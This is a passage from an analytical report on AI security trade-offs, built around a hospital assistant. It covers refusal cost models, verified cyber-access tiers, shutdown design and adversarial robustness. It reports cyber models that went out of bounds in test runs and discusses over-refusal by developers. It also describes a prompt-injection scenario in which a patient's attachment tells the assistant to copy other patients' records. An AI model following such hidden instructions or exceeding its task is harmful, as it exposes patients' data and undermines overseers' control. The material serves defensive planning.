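If helping an attacker is 100 times as bad as refusing a defender, so that A = 100 and D = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

| Chance that the asker is malicious | Average cost of answering | Average cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.98 | Refuse |
| 0.05%, after identity checks | 0.05 | 1.00 | Answer |

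If 2 of every 100 people the model refuses are attackers, the other 98 are honest defenders. Refusing is still the better choice, because the two attackers would do more damage than the defenders suffer from being refused.

An identity check must stop nearly all attackers to cut the chance that a requester is malicious from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Suppose 10,000 people ask, 200 of them malicious. If all 9,800 defenders pass the check and five attackers slip through, the chance that someone who passed is malicious is 5/9,805, or 0.05 per cent. If the check stopped only half of the attackers, 100 of the 9,900 people who passed would be malicious, or 1.01 per cent. That is still just above the threshold, so the developer should still refuse, despite having put everyone through the check.

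The threshold moves a lot with the two costs:

- A is the damage that the answer adds to what the attacker could have done anyway. If he could get nearly the same answer from a model he has downloaded, A might be only 10. The threshold then rises to 9 per cent, and the model should answer even without identity checks.
- D is larger in the middle of a break-in, when an hour's delay can cost the hospital its alerts. If A is 100 and D is 10, the threshold is also 9 per cent.
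- If the answer could help someone shut down a power grid, A might be 10,000. The threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and the model should refuse even people who have passed the check.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the developer that chooses them bears only part of the harm from helping attackers or refusing defenders. A news story about a model that helped hackers hurts its developer, while a technician who gets no answer rarely makes the news. Developers may therefore set D too low and refuse too often, although customers who meet too many refusals can switch to a competitor.

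A model can also give part of an answer. It could tell the technician how the program survives a restart and how to remove it, without writing code that survives a restart in the same way. Suppose the harm from this partial answer is 5 if the asker is an attacker and 0.2 if she is a defender who wanted more. At a 2 per cent chance of malice, the average harm is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.3, which is well below the harm from either refusing or answering in full. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* includes a sample reply in which the model declines to build an exploit but offers to write a defensive check and document how to detect and fix the flaw.

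### Verified access

In the competition study, claiming authority in the request did not help. Campbell proposes having the system around the model verify the user, and developers now do this by granting the permission to accounts whose owners they have checked. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

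| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on their own behalf | Malware analysis, incident response, checking and patching flaws |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, advanced research into flaws |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
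| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

The companies verify an organisation's legal identity and ask what its security team does. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. For its higher tiers, it also requires evidence such as security certificates or earlier test reports, and it reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests refused. Customers who enrol in Anthropic's programme must generally accept data retention.

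OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large gap between the company's tiers on an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue. The specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0 per cent. The test contains the kind of work Red is meant for, so Blue may still be useful for analysing malware. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for ordinary defensive work, which is what most hospitals would need.

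Blue has become narrower in another way. At the end of November 2026, it reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but the stronger GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models kept their standard safeguards unless the organisation also had approval for Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, which OpenAI released in November, requires another approval on top of Red.

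The hospital's technician would belong in Blue or Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Two days is a very long wait for a hospital whose alerts have stopped, so its security team should apply now. On most business accounts, approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on access for particular people or projects, so someone should send a test request afterwards.

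None of this would loosen the safeguards on the hospital's own assistant. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in anything that customers or other outsiders use, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can give the model instructions. These limits are sensible because the assistant has no reason to explain malware to a patient.

### Who is left out

A software tester who works alone can get Blue or Defense Access but not the higher tiers, however skilled they are. To apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and show recent work.

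An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained that the company may turn organisations down because it cannot confirm who they are or because their main business is not defensive work. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI's approved users include defence and law enforcement organisations. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, so a defender in a country with an intrusive government may find it hard to get the company's help, even though that government may be the one attacking them.

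Many others will never apply, because they have no security staff or don't know the programmes exist. Under the decision rule, verifying other defenders leaves those who don't apply worse off. If 5,000 of the 9,800 defenders in the earlier example get verified accounts, the 200 attackers are among the 5,000 people left unverified. The share of unverified people who are malicious doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, which gives the developer a stronger reason to refuse them all.

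OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises some of these defenders $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with American water and electricity suppliers, local governments and small banks. By early September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval.

Another route is to give defenders the results of a model's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when a user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. The hospital could buy a scanner that works this way, or hire a security firm that has access to a model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes such firms, which don't pass their access on to customers. The technician could ask her own question at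 three in the morning only if the hospital had hired a firm that answers calls at night.

### Objections from both sides

Some security researchers say that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Bianco makes the same argument, though he accepts that guardrails make sense for the general public. He writes that some months earlier, the leading hosted models were so much better than open models that their refusals were worth putting up with, but open models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

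If open models really are nearly as good as hosted ones for attacks, refusals hinder criminals very little, so A in the decision rule is small and hosted models should answer much more. If the best hosted models are far ahead, A is large and the refusals protect people. By OpenAI's own figures, its models differ considerably. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results have had limited independent checking so far, and they don't show how an open model would do.

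The researchers' case is therefore strongest for explaining malware and analysing attack logs, where GLM-5.2 was evidently good enough, and much weaker for writing new exploits. A developer could loosen its safeguards on malware explanation and log analysis for everyone but keep the checks on exploit writing.

The US government has instead moved to restrict access to models. In June 2026 it used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks, according to Forlini. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. If such a ban covered Chinese models like GLM-5.2, law-abiding American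 defenders would lose the fallback that Hugging Face used, while criminals could keep using the copies they already have.

A better argument for tight limits is that verifying users doesn't remove every risk. It reduces the chance that the person asking is malicious, but a thief can still use a stolen account. OpenAI has required physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Verification also doesn't stop a model from going beyond what an honest user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In OpenAI's tests without the safety instructions it uses in deployment, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 per cent of graded runs. For GPT-6 Cyber, the figure was 0.07 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia.

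The decision rule needs another term for this danger. If a model with reduced safeguards oversteps in a share m of its tasks, and each case does harm B, then letting it act adds m × B to the expected harm of answering, however honest the user is. With B = 100, this adds 5.51 for the older model, which is several times the harm of refusing a defender. It adds 0.07 for the newer model, and answering still does much less harm than refusing. The added harm is close to zero when the model only explains and has no tools to act with. If the hospital's technician gets verified access, she can safely use it to ask questions, but an agent with the same access should work on a copy of the infected server that is disconnected from the hospital's network.

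## Shutting a system down and keeping it available

Whether a system is safe to switch off depends on what people rely on it to do. Disconnecting an infected server is usually a sound security measure, but if the server carries the nurses' alerts, disconnecting it also puts patients at risk. The hospital therefore rated the availability of those alerts as high.

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a system can't cause the harm its owners want to prevent. A factory press is safe once it stops. An airliner has no such state until it lands, and a ventilator is safe only while it runs. Refineries and chemical plants have separate safety systems that take over when something goes wrong. As NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes them, sensors measure the process, a logic unit compares the readings with set limits, and devices such as valves bring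 the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. (Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment.)

Designers also have to choose what each part does when it loses power or crashes. A lock that fails open lets everybody through, so people can escape a fire, while a lock that fails closed protects the property behind it. Failing closed can also protect people, as in a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. A valve that closes on failure may stop a leak, but NIST points out that it may also cut off a system's cooling.

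The same choice applies to network equipment, which can permit or block all traffic when it fails. NIST normally requires a deliberate choice only for high-impact systems, but it extends the requirement to moderate-impact industrial systems because the choice can strongly affect how much damage a failure does.

Sometimes a designer can avoid choosing between safety and security. Many emergency exits have a push bar that always opens the door from the inside, while the outside stays locked.

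### Four AI systems

AI systems vary as much as doors and valves do.

| System | What happens if it simply stops | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | It may block a fast lane or an ambulance | Parked out of the traffic, which it can reach only while it still works |
| Coding agent (a model that writes and runs software by itself) | Work waits, but a half-finished change may break a program | Stopped, after it has finished or undone the current step |
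| Card-fraud detector | The bank has to approve or refuse every payment unchecked | Replaced by simpler rules, such as a limit on each payment |
| Model that predicts faults in a power plant's generator | The generator keeps running, and engineers return to a fixed maintenance schedule | Stopped, for days if necessary |

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a safe state, but here the car would have done less harm by staying where it was.

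Stopping a coding agent can cause problems even when nobody depends on it from one minute to the next. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave neither the old copy nor the new one complete. Programs it started may also keep running, and the passwords it holds stay valid, so whoever stops it has to deal with those too.

### Hidden instructions in an attachment

The hospital assistant does several jobs, and they have different safe states. Suppose a patient attaches a document to a message, and the software firm finds that it contains hidden instructions for the assistant to copy other patients' records into its replies. Finding out whether the assistant followed them will take four hours.

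About 1,667 messages arrive in four hours, and about 8 of them are emergencies. If the hospital switches the assistant off, nurses get no alerts for those 8. The hospital could instead cut the assistant's access to records and block its outgoing replies while keeping the alerts running. This stops the leak, because the hidden instructions need both the records and a way to send them out.

| Response for four hours | Emergencies without an alert | Main cost |
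|---|---|---|
| Switch everything off, with no substitute | 8.3 | Patients with heart attacks may wait for hours |
| Switch off, and let a simple program flag words such as "chest pain" | 2.5 | 83 false alerts |
| Switch off, and have four nurses read every message | Close to 0 | 14 hours of nurses' time |
| Cut records and replies, keep the alerts | 0.2 | Patients wait for bookings and answers |

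In the second row, we assume the simple program catches 70 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other messages. In the last row, we assume the assistant still recognises 98 per cent of emergencies.

While the alerts stay on, the assistant should stop opening attachments, and it should be able to raise alerts but not withdraw them. Patients should get a fixed reply, written by a person, that gives the emergency number and says ordinary answers will be late. The rule that checks patients' records for heart disease will stop working unless a separate program runs it. These changes can't be made at short notice if the software firm has built only one switch for the whole system.

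Full shutdown is still right in some cases. If an intruder has access to the servers and not just the model's input, cutting the assistant's permissions may achieve nothing, because the intruder can restore them. Shutdown is also right if the assistant is sending nurses so many false alerts that they can't find the real ones.

The hidden instructions may also have changed how the assistant sorts messages. Suppose two nurses are free to read messages. At half a minute each, they can read 240 of the 417 that arrive each hour, or 58 per cent. If the assistant is missing more than 42 per cent of emergencies and the nurses would otherwise rely on its sorting, the hospital does better to switch it off and have them read. The firm can check this in minutes by sending the assistant 50 old emergency messages. If it flags 49, the alerts can stay on. With four free nurses, the assistant's miss rate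 hardly matters, because they can read every message.

### What industrial operators do

Engineers who run physical plants faced this conflict before hospitals with chatbots did. According to NIST, information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity and availability. Industrial operators put safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. NIST also says that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable".

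Taken literally, this rule would forbid nearly every login, since each one delays somebody by a few seconds. It makes more sense as a rule about who decides, so that a security team can't accept a risk of injury without asking the people responsible for safety. The industrial order of priorities, which puts confidentiality last, also fits the hospital imperfectly. A patient hiding from a violent former partner needs her address kept confidential for her own safety, so its confidentiality shouldn't come last.

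In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries applied this thinking to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Their voluntary guidance is that an operator should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide beforehand how poor the AI's performance must be to require that switch, and should include ways to bypass the AI in its emergency plans. CISA also suggests that the supplier's contract specify when the operator may disable AI features.

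The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible information. The hospital isn't an industrial plant, but its assistant decides which messages a nurse sees first, and the same weakness applies. Without the assistant, more than ten nurses would have to read messages all day. That is a good reason to use it, but not a reason to go without a backup. The simple program that looks for "chest pain" is crude, but it could run all the time on a separate machine and would keep working if the model failed.

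Manual fallbacks also weaken over time. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI lose the skills to work without it. If the hospital has moved its receptionists away from the phones, it may have nobody to take over in an outage. To keep staff in practice, the hospital could switch the assistant off for one quiet hour a month, with enough nurses ready to read every message. There are about two emergencies in an average hour, so the exercise carries some risk, but much less than a real outage in which nobody remembers what to do.

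### When an attacker can use the switch

Suppose the hospital adopts a simple rule that any hidden instruction shuts the assistant down for four hours. An attacker could then keep it off permanently by sending an attachment with a hidden instruction every four hours. The hospital had planned for criminals who send 100,000 junk messages in an hour, but this rule would let them keep the assistant offline with six messages a day.

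The detector's ordinary mistakes could do nearly as much damage. If patients send 1,000 attachments a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 200 (illustrative figures), the five false alarms could keep the assistant off for 20 hours a day. CISA lists needless downtime from false alarms among the risks of AI in industry.

A shutdown control is therefore an asset to protect, like the alerts it can stop. Nigam and colleagues illustrate the general point with airbags. A carmaker can prevent accidental inflation by adding a "voter", a unit that inflates the airbag only if several independent sensors signal a crash. An attacker who tampers with the voter can still make the airbag inflate when there is no crash.

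In 2017 attackers got malicious software called Triton into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some controllers detected a fault, went to their safe state and shut the plant down. The shutdown was expensive, but with control of the safety system the attackers might have done worse by leaving the plant running with its protection disabled. The controllers had a physical key that can block reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. NIST recommends keeping such keys in the "Run" position except during programming, and suggests separate network equipment for safety systems.

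The hospital can apply the same idea by limiting what a detected attack sets off automatically. A suspicious attachment should be quarantined along with that patient's conversation, while everyone else's service continues. The nurse in charge should be able to cut off records and replies for the whole hospital within a minute and without anyone else's approval, because doing so by mistake would do little harm. Stopping the alerts should take two people, one of whom has checked that someone is ready to read the queue.

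An attacker could also do the opposite and keep the hospital from using its switch. The switch should cut the assistant's connections from outside, without relying on the model to obey an instruction to stop, and it should work even when the hospital's login system is down. The hospital can add a security goal that no message and no single person can stop the emergency alerts, and that the nurse in charge can always stop the assistant from accessing records and sending replies.

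### Getting in without a login

Kolb and colleagues also note that passwords protect patients' medical data but get in the way in an emergency. Similarly, NIST warns that a forgotten password could lock an operator out of a console that controls a dangerous process at a critical moment. Where a password is unsuitable for a console, NIST suggests physical or network isolation, so a locked control room may have to replace the password. It also recommends that organisations store copies of shared and administrator passwords somewhere secure that staff can reach in an emergency.

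Hospitals often handle this with "break-glass" access. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department and the doctor has no permission to open his record. She presses an emergency button and types a reason. The system then shows her the record for an hour and notifies the hospital's privacy officer. American health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for accessing electronic records in an emergency.

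This replaces a barrier with a later check, so it depends on somebody doing the check. A privacy officer can look into five uses a day. If ordinary permissions are so narrow that staff press the button 300 times a day, nobody will look into them, and a snooping employee will go unnoticed.

A check afterwards can also come too late, because if the violent former partner works at the hospital, he needs to see the address only once to find the patient. The emergency view should therefore show allergies, medicines and illnesses but leave out the address and the next appointment, which a doctor treating an unconscious patient doesn't need.

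The assistant should have no emergency access. An attacker can easily write hidden instructions that say a patient is dying, and a model that judges such claims for itself can be fooled by a convincing one. Only staff with a card should be able to press the button. Patients who have forgotten their passwords don't need it, because the hospital can let them write to a nurse without logging in.

### Patches that undo an approval

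Security teams want to install patches quickly, because attackers often learn of a flaw at the same time as everyone else. Safety approvals depend on tests of a particular version, and a patch creates a different one. According to NIST, patching is slow in industry because the supplier and the operator both need to test an update thoroughly, the operator has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need validating again. Until the patch is installed, the operator is running a system with a known flaw.

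The conflict is worse for trained models. A patch to ordinary software may change a few lines, and engineers can work out what else those lines affect. Retraining a model to ignore hidden instructions may change how it sorts every message. If the new version resists those instructions but recognises 96 per cent of emergencies instead of 98, the hospital will miss two a day instead of one.

Most of the work in testing is writing 4,500 realistic emergency messages and having doctors check them, so the hospital can shorten the delay by preparing them in advance. It can then run the old and new versions on them overnight. In this example the old version would miss about 90 and the new one about 180, a difference too large to be chance. The hospital has to keep the messages secret from the developer, for the same reason that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps its puzzles private. While the test runs,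 the hospital can have people open the attachments, which removes the most exposed route. NIST calls such measures compensating controls.

Regulators have tried to reduce the conflict by approving changes in advance. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device that uses AI describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan once, with the original application, and the maker needs no new application for changes the plan covers. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

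This suits scheduled retraining better than an attack nobody foresaw. A maker could perhaps plan for a class of fixes by promising to release a model retrained to resist new hidden instructions only if it recognises at least as many emergencies as the old one.

A 2022 US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that this distinction sets the timetable for patches. The FDA (2026) finalised its latest recommendations on these duties in February, replacing a version from June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor, mainly to match a new rule on quality systems.

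The FDA doesn't usually need to review changes that only strengthen a device's security. A maker would struggle to claim that exemption for a retrained model, because retraining may also have changed its medical behaviour.

The EU AI Act takes the planned-change approach for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. These systems don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider decided on and documented at the first one.

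Car regulators disagree more sharply about who should act first:

- In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 156, a carmaker needs an approved process for software updates. It must work out whether each update affects anything the authorities approved, and if so go back to them. If an update fails halfway, the car has to return to the previous version or go into a safe state.
- In February 2025 China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars.
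- In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and can update them without asking. The regulator mostly acts through recalls. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars that could hit gates and chains, months after it had already replaced that software.

The American approach gets repairs onto the road fastest, which is valuable when a fault is dangerous, but the public has to rely on the company to test the repair properly. Prior approval gives outsiders a chance to catch a bad update, but the old fault stays in place while they check. For a model that changes every few months, approving the test and the pass mark in advance seems the best of these arrangements, as long as the maker can't choose an easy test.

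These rules don't address the risk that the developer, which runs the model on its own servers, may retire the old version on a date of its choosing. The contract should therefore give the hospital advance notice and a period in which both versions are available, long enough to run the 4,500 messages and deal with the results. If the new version fails, the hospital will need that time to find another model or recruit enough nurses to read the queue.

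## Resistance to attack and everyday performance

In the patching example, the model that resisted hidden instructions also recognised fewer emergencies. Researchers have seen this kind of loss so often that some think it is unavoidable. Their argument starts from the different measures of failure used in safety and security.

### Average loss and worst loss

Safety engineers mostly want a system to do well on the inputs it ordinarily receives. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write this aim as making the following number small:

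E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, such as a patient's message, and y is the right answer, such as "emergency". θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over the mix of inputs the system receives in use.

To allow for an attacker, they change the formula to

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where the maximum runs over every δ in Δ

δ is a change that the attacker makes to the input, and Δ is the set of all changes he is able to make. With pictures, researchers usually let him alter each pixel by at most a small amount, ε. For each input he picks the change that does the most damage, and the average comes afterwards.

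Suppose the hospital counts a false alert as a loss of 1 and a missed emergency as a loss of 1,000. On the illustrative day, the assistant missed one emergency and raised 199 false alerts, so the average loss per message was 1,199/10,000, or about 0.12. If an attacker could reword any message enough to hide an emergency or fake one, the same assistant would miss all 50 of that day's emergencies and raise false alerts for the other 9,950 messages. The average loss would then be 59,950/10,000, or about 6, which is 50 times as high.

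The second formula still averages over patients. The hospital's security goals are stricter, because a single success by a tester fails them. They concern the largest loss that any input could cause, which here is 1,000. Qi and colleagues describe security this way, as a game in which the defender tries to minimize the attacker's best result.

### The 2018 result

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset on which nobody can do well by both measures. In hospital terms, half of all messages are urgent and half are routine. The patient ticks a box to say which, and the box is right with probability p (0.95 in the paper's example). There are also d weak clues, such as small habits of wording. Each is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +η for urgent messages and −η for routine ones.

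If there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03, any single clue is almost useless, but their average is very informative because its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its centre is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses only the average's sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 2η, or 0.06, moves the centre from +0.03 to −0.03. The same classifier is then wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time, although each clue has moved by only 6 per cent of its normal spread.

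Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most e, its accuracy under this attack is at most

p/(1 − p) × e

With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19. Counting messages shows why. In 10,000 ordinary messages, the box is wrong in 500, while the weak clues usually point the right way. If the attacker reverses the weak clues in 10,000 other messages, there are 9,500 in which the box is right and the weak clues point the wrong way. The classifier can't tell these two groups apart, since in both the box and the weak clues disagree. If it makes only 100 mistakes on the ordinary messages, it can trust the box in at most 100 of the 500, or one in five. It will then trust the box in only one in five of the 9,500 as well, which gives 1,900 right answers out of 10,000, or 19 per cent. (In the other 500 attacked messages every clue is misleading,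 so they don't help.)

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the box achieves the results in the last row. Its ordinary accuracy is nearly five points lower, but the attack does not reduce it further.

The result depends on an attacker who can make the weak clues of an urgent message look exactly like those of a routine one. If the attacker could shift each clue by only half of η, the average would still be 1.5 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the simple classifier would be right 93 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the box sometimes being wrong, because otherwise a classifier could rely on the box alone.

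Evidence from real models also suggested a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and fitted a formula relating a model's accuracy to the size of the image change needed to fool it. By that formula, raising ordinary accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent cuts the necessary change by about two-thirds. One explanation is that a model must react to small details to tell similar breeds of dog apart, and an attacker can alter those details.

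### Who disputes it

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* whether real pictures resemble the invented data. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two closest training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value. Experiments usually let an attacker change each value by at most 0.031, which is far too little to turn a picture from one class into one from another. The classes in the other three collections they measured were also well separated, once they set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

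They then prove that a perfect classifier exists for such data. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each picture to the nearest class. A picture that an attacker moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

This proof is hard to apply in practice because it requires a classifier built from every picture that could belong to each class. Nobody can train such a classifier directly, and Yang and colleagues found that the usual methods still reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first of those methods is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly finds the most damaging change to each training picture and adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly.

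| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, which penalises a model if small changes alter its answer | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training | 84.7% | 52.3% |

Dropout improved both figures, which supports the view that some of the loss comes from the training methods. But the best-protected model was still nine points behind on ordinary pictures.

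The argument from separation is also weaker for text. "I have chest pain" and "I have no chest pain" differ by one word. An attacker who can add that word changes the meaning of the message, so no classifier can be expected to resist the attack. Pictures have a similar limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and predicted that, with larger models and more data, accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. In a small test, human accuracy seemed to level off there too, because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels.

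The newest theoretical work is more favourable to achieving both accuracy and robustness. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the best possible ordinary classifier with the best one against an attacker of strength ε. They show that the two classifiers' dividing lines are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the ordinary classifier's line is smooth. Quartering the attacker's strength therefore at least halves the limit on the gap. This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because Morris and colleagues assume smoothly varying data, which rules out a feature with only two possible values.

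Their result holds for unlimited data and classifiers flexible enough to draw any dividing line. With limited data, the number of examples needed grows roughly as (1/ε)²ᵈ, where d is how many numbers describe each input. For ten numbers and an ε of 0.1, that is already 10²⁰ examples, and even a small photograph takes thousands of numbers to describe. Developers can't collect nearly that many examples, so the theorem is poor evidence about the models they can build.

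### The cost in trained models

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 attack-trained image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design:

| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points behind a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), small change to every pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |
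| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), small change to every pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |

About half of the matches are approximations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. When Bunzel counted only exact matches, the gaps ran from 4 to 14 points. Two models beat their matched ordinary versions by about 0.4 points, so a loss is usual but not universal. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle, and lists extra unlabelled data among the partial remedies.

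Training against attacks can even improve ordinary accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as they added data. Qi and colleagues, however, cite work showing that making a model more resistant to attack can make it worse at handling natural changes in its inputs. At the hospital, a hardened model could do worse when a new clinic brings in patients who write differently.

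To decide whether this kind of loss is worth accepting, the hospital needs to estimate how often attacks happen. Suppose the ordinary model recognises 98 per cent of normal emergency messages and 20 per cent of those an attacker has altered, while a hardened model recognises 95 and 75 per cent. The ordinary model then misses fewer emergencies overall unless attackers alter more than about one in 19 emergency messages, and the real share is surely far lower.

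But an attacker may care about only one patient. If her former partner can tamper with the messages the hospital receives, the ordinary model will miss her emergency four times out of five, despite its good average. The hospital could run both models and alert a nurse if either one flags a message. An attacker would then have to fool both models to hide an emergency, but only one to flood the nurses with false alerts.

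### Training against attacks can expose the training data

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six ways of training image classifiers to resist attacks. All six made it easier for an outsider to tell whether a particular person's data was used in training, which is called membership inference. This is probably because the training keeps the model's answer steady when a training example is changed slightly, which gives each example more influence on the model.

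The outsider's advantage ranges from 0, no better than a coin toss, to 1, always right. Compared with ordinary training, it rose by as much as 4.5 times for a collection of faces, 2 times for pictures of clothing and 3.5 times for CIFAR-10.

The simplest form of the attack is to guess that a picture was used in training if the model classifies it correctly, and that it wasn't if the model gets it wrong. Song and colleagues examined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that was right on 99 per cent of its training pictures and 87 per cent of new ones. If half of the pictures come from the training set, the guess is correct (99 + 13)/2, or 56 per cent of the time. For an ordinary model, with accuracies of 100 and 95 per cent, it is correct 52.5 per cent of the time.

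Song and colleagues also devised attacks that use the model's answers to altered pictures to infer whether a picture was used in training. Accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues suggest how much the altered pictures can add. Their adversarially trained model withstood attempts to make it answer wrongly on about 93 per cent of its training pictures but only 44 per cent of new ones. Someone who guessed that a picture was used in training whenever the model withstood such an attempt would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Dropout, which improved both ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack, also narrowed the gap between training pictures and new ones for TRADES from 43 to 26 points, so it would probably have protected privacy too.

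These experiments used image classifiers from 2019 and 2020, so the multiples can't be applied to a language model trained to ignore hidden instructions. If the software firm wants to use real referral letters to harden the assistant, the hospital should have the firm run a membership test before and after the training. Invented letters would be simpler because they contain no real patients to identify.

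### Limiting what an agent can do

The hospital can also leave the model as it is and restrict the software around it. Sun and colleagues argue that such restrictions hold up better than defences inside the model. They borrow a formula from communications engineering:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

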